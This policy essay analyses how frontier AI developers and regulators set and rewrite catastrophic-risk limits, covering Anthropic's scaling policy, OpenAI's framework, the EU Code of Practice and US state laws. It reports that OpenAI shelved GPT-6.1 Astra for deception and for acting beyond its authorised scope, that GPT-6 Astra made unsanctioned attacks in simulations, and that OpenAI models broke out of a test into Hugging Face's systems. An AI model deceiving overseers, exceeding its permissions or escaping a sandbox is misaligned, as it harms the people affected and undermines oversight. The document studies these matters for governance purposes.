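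Before version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes two main commitments about models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. Both commitments depend on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic often won't know what they are doing.

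Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one with excellent safeguards and one that publishes nothing. Neither commitment applies, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from both. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but an outsider couldn't measure how much headroom remains before it would do so.

### Thresholds rewritten as models approached them

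Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research several times in 2026. The threshold now also determines when the commitments about competitors apply.

| Version | What a model had to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration of AI development. |
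| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, but Anthropic specified that progress in AI's overall capabilities must double, not researchers' productivity. |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly cause a doubling of progress that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. |

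The timing of the February change looks bad. On 10 February Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it removed that threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the replacement matched Anthropic's earlier interpretation of the next threshold up. Claude Opus 4.6 had been close to the nearest threshold and was now much further from it, though the model hadn't changed.

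If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a similar argument. Readers lost the standard that the case had to meet, but they lost less information than this change suggests, because Anthropic had already decided to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without first determining whether the model had crossed the threshold.

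Anthropic described the April change as a clarification. But for anyone who had read the February wording to mean productivity, the change made the threshold harder to cross, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

In July Anthropic settled another ambiguity by saying that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace was constant or slowing. Suppose AI normally improves by 10 points a year on some scale. A chip shortage would cut that to 5, but AI tools double it back to 10. Because the overall pace is normal, the threshold is not crossed, even though progress could jump to 20 points a year if the shortage ended. Whether the threshold is crossed can therefore depend on the supply of chips. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is more likely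 to continue than to accelerate, which is sensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress.

The revision of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify as looser or stricter. In February it covered models that could significantly help a team with experts and moderate resources make a weapon far more damaging than Covid-19. Since May the weapon has only had to be about as damaging as Covid-19, so more weapons count. But the model now has to provide more help, enough for a well-funded team with recent PhD graduates to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that greatly helped experts but couldn't replace such a specialist might have crossed the February threshold but not the May one.

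The new wording compares the model's help with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. One clear advantage is that this baseline stays the same even as rivals release more dangerous models.

Anthropic had also loosened its policy in smaller ways before 2026. In October 2024 it dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and a threshold. It said that its tests couldn't establish such a buffer with confidence, and that the tests in one area hadn't been designed to. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, shortly after missing a deadline by three days.

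In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological danger comes from many people getting unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic needed to meet it.

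Anthropic makes most of these changes easy to find. It keeps old versions online, logs its reasons, and has published redlines (copies with every edit marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Its page lists no redline for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, so a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would have been more useful. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn that a threshold has moved until after the decision.

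### Rivals' safeguards in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI also states its limit in words. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the same requirement also applies during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor, but complained that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

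OpenAI announced that version in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. The conditions attached to it got less attention. According to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), OpenAI would first:

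- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions assign the burden of proof better than Anthropic's do. If OpenAI can't tell how dangerous a rival's system is, its requirements should stay as they are, whereas Anthropic's stronger commitments lapse when it lacks evidence about rivals. But the condition about overall risk is weak. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a similar one from OpenAI may add little to total risk, so OpenAI could meet the condition most easily in the situation the clause is meant for.

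In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's two lists of 2026 follow much the same logic, although Anthropic separated them more clearly.

The companies have moved in different directions on which harms to count. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

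In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which it had listed only as an area to investigate. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to see these risks as unlikely to be catastrophic. Six months later, OpenAI declared that one of its models had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

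OpenAI is rewriting its framework to cover training as well as deployment, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At the end of September, it was still working on rules to codify its new practices.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's main justification is a collective-action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

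Whether a pause reduces risk depends on how many users switch to a less careful developer. Suppose two developers have the same number of users. The careful developer's models create a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and the careless developer's create 3 in 10,000, so the total is 4 in 10,000. If the careful developer withdrew its models and all its users switched, the careless developer's risk would double, raising the total to 6 in 10,000. If only a quarter switched, the total would fall to 3.75 in 10,000. The pause would lower the total if fewer than a third switched. This calculation leaves out the effect of a pause on everyone else. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act.

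Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

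Anthropic might also have needed some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It was right to reject that option, because when a company openly gives up a promise, outsiders can at least see that it has done so.

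Williams and Freund describe another reason, which is that thresholds discourage honesty when declaring them crossed is expensive. A developer that would then have to add safeguards or pause has an incentive to find that its model hasn't quite crossed the threshold. Koessler and colleagues had the same worry about numerical risk limits.

OpenAI has since shown that a developer can resist this incentive. In August 2026 it said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its Critical cybersecurity threshold, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. In response, OpenAI tightened security, increased monitoring and kept many jobs involving Astra paused until they met the new standard. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed for the model use it covered. OpenAI had also halted one type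 of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that type was still on hold.

The example is encouraging but not typical. OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, so their hacking abilities were already hard to deny. A developer with ambiguous results and no public incident would find it much easier to conclude that a model was still below the threshold.

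### What GovAI researchers and critics concluded

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have left its promise to pause in place and honoured it, which Anthropic believed would have meant falling behind. It could have left the promise in place and used the exception for rivals when the time came, or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because relying on the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

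That incentive remains, although the board and the trust must now approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on such an argument. Anthropic has also promised to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

They welcome the reports on internal models and the new public list of safety goals, and they note that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguards if it could adopt them at a similar cost. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although they had doubted that it would ever pause. If Anthropic reported that the risk was too high but defended the release, it would attract much less attention than if it broke a promise. Eleven other companies have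 adopted similar policies, and some may copy Anthropic's retreat without adding the reports.

They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They say that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for governments to intervene and for frontier developers to act together, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. OpenAI had not yet published its detailed proposals for doing this.

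Harsher critics say Anthropic let people believe the old promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly concedes this in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned it might if rivals made no similar commitments, but he admits that readers could easily have read the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

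The critics have the stronger argument. A limit that a company can revise is still useful if revising it would embarrass the company, which happens only if people took the limit seriously. If Anthropic revises its next limit too, fewer people will object.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

An internal standard can still stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting what it had done.

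The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was costly for OpenAI because its annual developer event was the next day and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jasper Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should be making such decisions, because a competitor with the same test results might release its model anyway.

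Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell short, because the company hasn't published the standard it used. If the standard is the previous model's behaviour, it would prevent risk from rising a little with each release, which a marginal limit allows. But it wouldn't help if the previous model was already too dangerous. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A limit on absolute risk would have applied to both Astra and the model that fell short.

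### How to regain headroom without reducing risk

Suppose a developer has promised to keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe, defined as an attack or accident that kills at least 1,000 people, below 1 in 10,000. Its best estimate for all its models together is 2 in 10,000, twice its limit. Each change in the table would let it report twofold headroom with the same models, safeguards and evidence.

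| Change | New comparison | Disclosure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the risk added to a rivals' baseline of 1.5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000 | The absolute estimate, with a dated list of the models in the baseline |
| Give each of four risk types the full limit | 0.5 in 10,000 for each type against 1 in 10,000 | The total for all types |
| Give each of four models the full limit | 0.5 in 10,000 for each model against 1 in 10,000 | The total for all models, including those only staff use |
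| Apply the yearly limit to one quarter | 0.5 in 10,000 a quarter against 1 in 10,000 | The period next to both figures, and a twelve-month estimate |
| Raise the limit to 4 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 against 4 in 10,000 | A dated history of the limit, and headroom against the original |
| Count only catastrophes that kill at least 10,000 people, a quarter of the total risk | 0.5 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000 | The estimate under the old definition, and a list of excluded harms |

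The rivals' baseline is the most defensible of these, because a developer's board should know how much withdrawing its models would reduce the risk. Here, attackers would switch to rivals' models, so the risk would fall only from 2 to 1.5 in 10,000. But that doesn't make the risk tolerable. If attackers could switch with no difficulty, each company would add nothing to the risk the others already created, and every company could report unlimited headroom however high the total risk was.

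Separate limits for biological attacks, chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control are also reasonable if they add up to the overall limit. In this example, each type would get 0.25 in 10,000, and a type with a risk of 0.5 in 10,000 would be at twice its limit, just as the company is at twice its overall limit. The same applies to separate limits for models. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover its public models together but rate each threat separately, so they avoid the problem for models but not for threats.

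A developer that reports quarterly could innocently compare a three-month risk estimate with an annual limit. If the annual limit is 1 in 10,000, the correct limit for three months would be about 0.25 in 10,000.

Raising the number is the crudest way to rewrite a limit and the easiest to spot, provided the old number is still published. The developer may have a good argument for raising it, perhaps that its models have become far more useful to medicine. If so, it should publish that argument alongside the headroom it would have had under the old limit.

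Narrowing the harm that the limit covers is harder to notice because the limit is still "1 in 10,000". But a limit for worse accidents should be stricter. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, the developer's limit for catastrophes with at least 10,000 deaths would be 1 in a million, and its risk would be 50 times that limit. The developer could similarly reduce its estimated risk by leaving out a category, such as persuasion, or a type of attacker, such as insiders. A reader would need an estimate of the excluded risk to tell whether the omission mattered.

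Each of the first four changes increases the reported headroom fourfold, so together they increase it 256-fold. A developer that measured only its addition to the baseline, and applied the full yearly limit separately to each risk type, for each model, in each quarter, would be comparing a risk of about 1 in 1.3 million with a limit of 1 in 10,000. It would report 128-fold headroom while running twice the risk it had promised not to exceed. It would not need to change its estimation method, which is the change that helped JPMorgan.

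Most of these changes would be obvious if the developer reported on both the old and new basis, perhaps for a year, as with a new estimation method. This would also work for capability thresholds. When Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research in February 2026, it could have kept reporting in each Risk Report whether its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Readers would then have known if its models crossed the old threshold, even though crossing it no longer obliged the company to do anything.

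## The EU Code of Practice and US state reporting laws

The European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to document how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers increasingly also have to explain changes to their own limits. None of these laws requires a developer to state an acceptable probability of catastrophe, though the EU's system comes fairly close to asking for headroom.

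The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter for the European Commission. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the Commission can still object to what a signatory does.

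### What signatories must decide

The Code's fourth commitment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, contains the comparison with a limit. A signatory must "describe and justify" how it will determine whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For each risk, it sets measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and it may add risk estimates to the definition. Every signatory must assess a list of risks that includes cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Code allows criteria without capability tiers only for risks outside that list. A signatory could therefore add a yearly probability to its tier for cyberattacks, but it couldn't use the probability alone.

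Signatories must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. If the model reaches the top tier, they must add another above it. There is therefore always some distance to the next tier, however dangerous the model is, so that distance does not measure headroom.

Signatories apply their criteria with a safety margin, which must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as something to consider. A developer could use its record of accuracy to set an allowance like the one Benjamin and colleagues derived from the space shuttle's record, but only if its past estimates were numerical.

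A signatory "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. This is stricter than Koessler and colleagues' proposal, in which exceeding a limit starts a review. Signatories must also act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, much like an insurer's amber trigger.

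### How much of a headroom report this provides

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory normally sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The table compares the Code's requirements with the seven-line form suggested earlier for AI developers.

| Line of the form | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Limit | Capability tiers or other criteria for each risk, with reasons |
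| Estimate | Probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words |
| Range | Details of the safety margin, but no numerical range |
| Headroom | A "detailed justification" for calling the risk acceptable |
| Change and cause | A log of how and why the report or the company's safety framework changed |
| Triggers | Foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail, and a duty not to proceed if a risk is unacceptable |
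| Sign-off | A description of how the company decided to proceed |

A signatory could fill in the missing numbers without breaking any rule. The Code's examples of acceptable formats include a probability range in percent combined with a damage range in euros. Suppose a company accepts at most a 0.01% yearly chance that its model enables a cyberattack costing €1 billion or more, and estimates the chance at 0.001% to 0.005%. Its headroom is between twofold and tenfold. Another signatory could also comply by rating the same risk "moderate" and comparing its model with a tier based on a test score, but then nobody could tell which company was closer to causing a disaster.

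GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. It also finds that evaluations concentrate on ordinary public access and pay less consistent attention to arrangements such as trusted access programmes. A developer could have plenty of headroom for the public version of a model but much less for a version with fewer restrictions.

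The Code requires one forecast that resembles headroom measured in time. For each risk with tiers, a signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. The AI Office can later compare the forecast with what happened, which it can't easily do with an estimate of catastrophic risk. If a company kept reaching tiers a year earlier than it had forecast, that would show that its margins were too small.

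Signatories update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include a model whose abilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. Such a model can still become riskier if more criminals learn to use it. Signatories must update the report if incidents or new evidence seriously undermine the old justification, but a gradual increase in risk might not trigger that requirement.

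The AI Office receives these reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For the public, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The system therefore shares some of the weakness of insurers' own risk and solvency assessments, because a supervisor can follow the details but outsiders mostly can't.

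### Choices that look technical

Because the developer writes the criteria, much depends on how closely the AI Office examines them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code leaves companies to decide which judgements are worth disclosing and what counts as an adequate reason. For example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks in OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI had to decide whether the model was unable or unwilling to do them. It counted refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model.

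That choice can change a risk estimate considerably. If a model completes 50 of 100 tasks and refuses 20, its score is 70% under OpenAI's rule and 50% if refusals count as failures. A developer that switched from the first rule to the second could gain headroom without changing the model. The switch might appear in the Code's change log, but only if the company considered it important enough to mention.

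Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a standard list of the points at which developers make such value judgements. Each company would record its choice and reasons at every point, so the AI Office could see which companies' choices were unusual. For headroom, the list could include the baseline, the period and the statistic taken from the range of estimates. The list would expose lenient choices but wouldn't prevent them, because companies would still make the choices themselves.

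The Code does more to separate the people who estimate risk from those who profit from taking it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring that it is adequate. A company can meet the monitoring requirement by appointing an executive who doesn't also run research or products. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lacked that separation when one of its employees built the model that halved its reported risk.

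Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test a released model, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October 2026 review. These terms probably wouldn't have covered that review, because METR was reviewing a report, not testing a model.

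### Who has signed and what the AI Office has done

The European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the smaller signatories may have no model that the chapter covers, since its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

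Meta declined to sign the Code. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had not signed by early 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act if it offers a covered model in the EU, but must show compliance another way.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

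On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI companies, found the Office very cooperative before August but more demanding afterwards. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

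Staffing may limit how much the Commission can check. The chapter's drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Shortly before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Disputing one company's estimate could occupy several specialists for months.

The Office also depends on companies to learn what their models are doing. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai). Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, and the European Commission is seeking expert advice on "embedded evaluations" through its *Call for participants*.

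### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't have to set a limit on risk. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This would disclose many of the rewritten limits described above, though only after the change.

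The law defines how severe a catastrophe must be, which is one part of a risk tolerance. It covers certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Adding a maximum yearly probability would turn this definition into a limit with the same severity threshold for every developer.

SB 53 also requires regular reporting on models that only the developer's staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the nearest American equivalent to a quarterly headroom report, but the developer can write the summary without any numbers, and the public doesn't receive it.

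The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Even so, a cautious company lawyer would probably prefer "low" to "1 in 20,000", because a vague word is harder to prove false. A regulator that wanted numbers would have to make clear that it wouldn't punish honest estimates that turned out to be wrong.

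In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's general approach. They argue that regulating too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government bodies a role in verifying it. They accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They also leave open how detailed companies' frameworks should be, so officials could still encourage developers to include a numerical limit.

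New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

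| | Must the developer state a limit? | Must it disclose and justify changes? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, for each risk, but not as a probability | Yes, to the AI Office within five business days | The AI Office, and outside evaluators in some cases |
| California SB 53 | Capability thresholds only | Yes, publicly within 30 days | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries |
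| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | State officials |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Probably similar to California | State officials, and independent auditors from 2028 |

Illinois's audits could add a lot if developers had numerical risk limits. An auditor could then examine the evidence behind an estimate, check the calculation, and report whether the developer was within its limit. If a framework only promises to keep risk acceptable, the auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedures but has no fixed standard for judging the result. The signature on an American insurer's self-assessment has the same shortcoming.

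Auditors also need to be independent of the company that pays them. Gabriel Weil argues in the magazine AI Frontiers that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. Weil would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. That incentive weakens when a catastrophe could cost more than the insurer can pay, as legal liability does for oil operators.

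### A federal minimum standard

Norway's experience suggested that authorities should set the limit themselves. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes something similar for the United States. ARI says the federal government already regularly prevents frontier releases, but on "unspecified criteria".

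Under ARI's plan, a regulator would set minimum standards for each developer's safety framework in five areas, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer could then no longer avoid a violation by lowering its own standard. The regulator would update the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' practices and independent research. It could relax technical requirements if safety science improved, but each update would have to preserve at least the safety margin set by the previous one.

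Government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices. Accredited private firms might later check whether developers followed their frameworks, but only the government would judge whether those frameworks were good enough. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research, and report any major change within four business days. ARI would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. This should encourage candour, which is much the same reason that European law doesn't turn an insurer's self-assessment into a capital requirement.

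However, ARI's thresholds concern a model's behaviour or its test results, not the probability of a catastrophe, so the promise never to reduce the safety margin is hard to check. Suppose the regulator replaces a rule that filters must block 95% of dangerous requests with one that requires a 90% filter and better monitoring of users. To know whether the margin had grown or shrunk, the regulator would need to estimate the risk under both rules. Those estimates would provide most of what it needed to calculate headroom.

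A standard that can only tighten also affects what companies reveal. ARI wants the regulator to raise the minimum when a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard. A developer might therefore not disclose an expensive safeguard, to avoid making it compulsory, although a company that already had it might want its rivals to have to pay for it too.

Martino Lena objects more fundamentally that it is "overly optimistic" to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast. ARI partly agrees, acknowledging that developers have the deepest expertise and that automated research could move faster than the regulator's cycle. In response, it proposes the quarterly filings and an emergency power to halt development or recall a model. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This limit is a reasonable safeguard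 against arbitrary government action, but it gives officials only three days to prepare a case about a system they may barely understand.

ARI also expects that the government may be unable to conduct every examination as the industry grows, and no healthy market of private examiners exists yet. In the last phase of its plan, a developer would choose one examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign another. This would partly answer Weil's objection because, although a developer could still pick a lenient examiner, a large difference between the two findings would trigger a review.

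### Scenarios written by the government

A developer also gains headroom if it fails to think of a dangerous scenario. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government write scenarios for AI catastrophes and have insurers estimate the losses. They would model this on the Treasury's annual terrorism-insurance exercise, the source of the Atlanta car bomb scenario, which works as follows:

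1. The Treasury describes one imaginary attack in detail. In 2026, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.
2. It specifies the crash coordinates, the kinds of buildings affected and how long the cloud service takes to recover.
3. Insurers estimate their losses and how these would be divided between themselves and the government. All but the smallest must take part.
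4. An outside organisation combines the answers and removes the companies' names before the Treasury sees them.

At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues put spending on the terrorism programme at only $4 million to $7 million a year. They think even the written scenarios would help officials find weaknesses and plan countermeasures.

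The exercise would let a regulator control the scenario and get an estimate of its severity from people who don't build AI. But like the scenarios Lederer described for insurers, it estimates what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely one is.

The government could fill this gap by asking every developer to estimate the yearly chance that its models would substantially help cause the scenario. If three developers with similar models answered 1 in 200,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000, at least two of them would be wrong. A regulator could ask each to explain its answer even before anyone had agreed on a limit.

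Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes may be much less predictable than terrorist attacks and could spread around the world, with one disaster setting off others. But they argue that many of the final harms, such as a cloud outage, would resemble events insurers already study. They also point out that insuring against terrorism looked hopeless in late 2001 and is now an established business. This is a good reason to try the exercise, but a weaker reason to trust its first results. Insurers would also tend to overlook harm to people and property they don't cover, which could be most of the harm in a pandemic.

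Another objection is that official disaster stories would make people more afraid of AI than they should be. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to play down the least plausible disasters, but it's hard to see how it would if insurers take the attack as given and estimate only the losses. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter and other co-authors, answers the objection better because its underwriters also estimate the probability.

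The Treasury has used a new scenario each year since at least 2020. To measure headroom, the government would need to repeat some scenarios, since a developer's answers about a bioweapon one year and a cyberattack the next wouldn't show whether its risk was rising. It would also need new ones, because a developer that knew all the questions in advance could build safeguards for those scenarios and neglect the rest.
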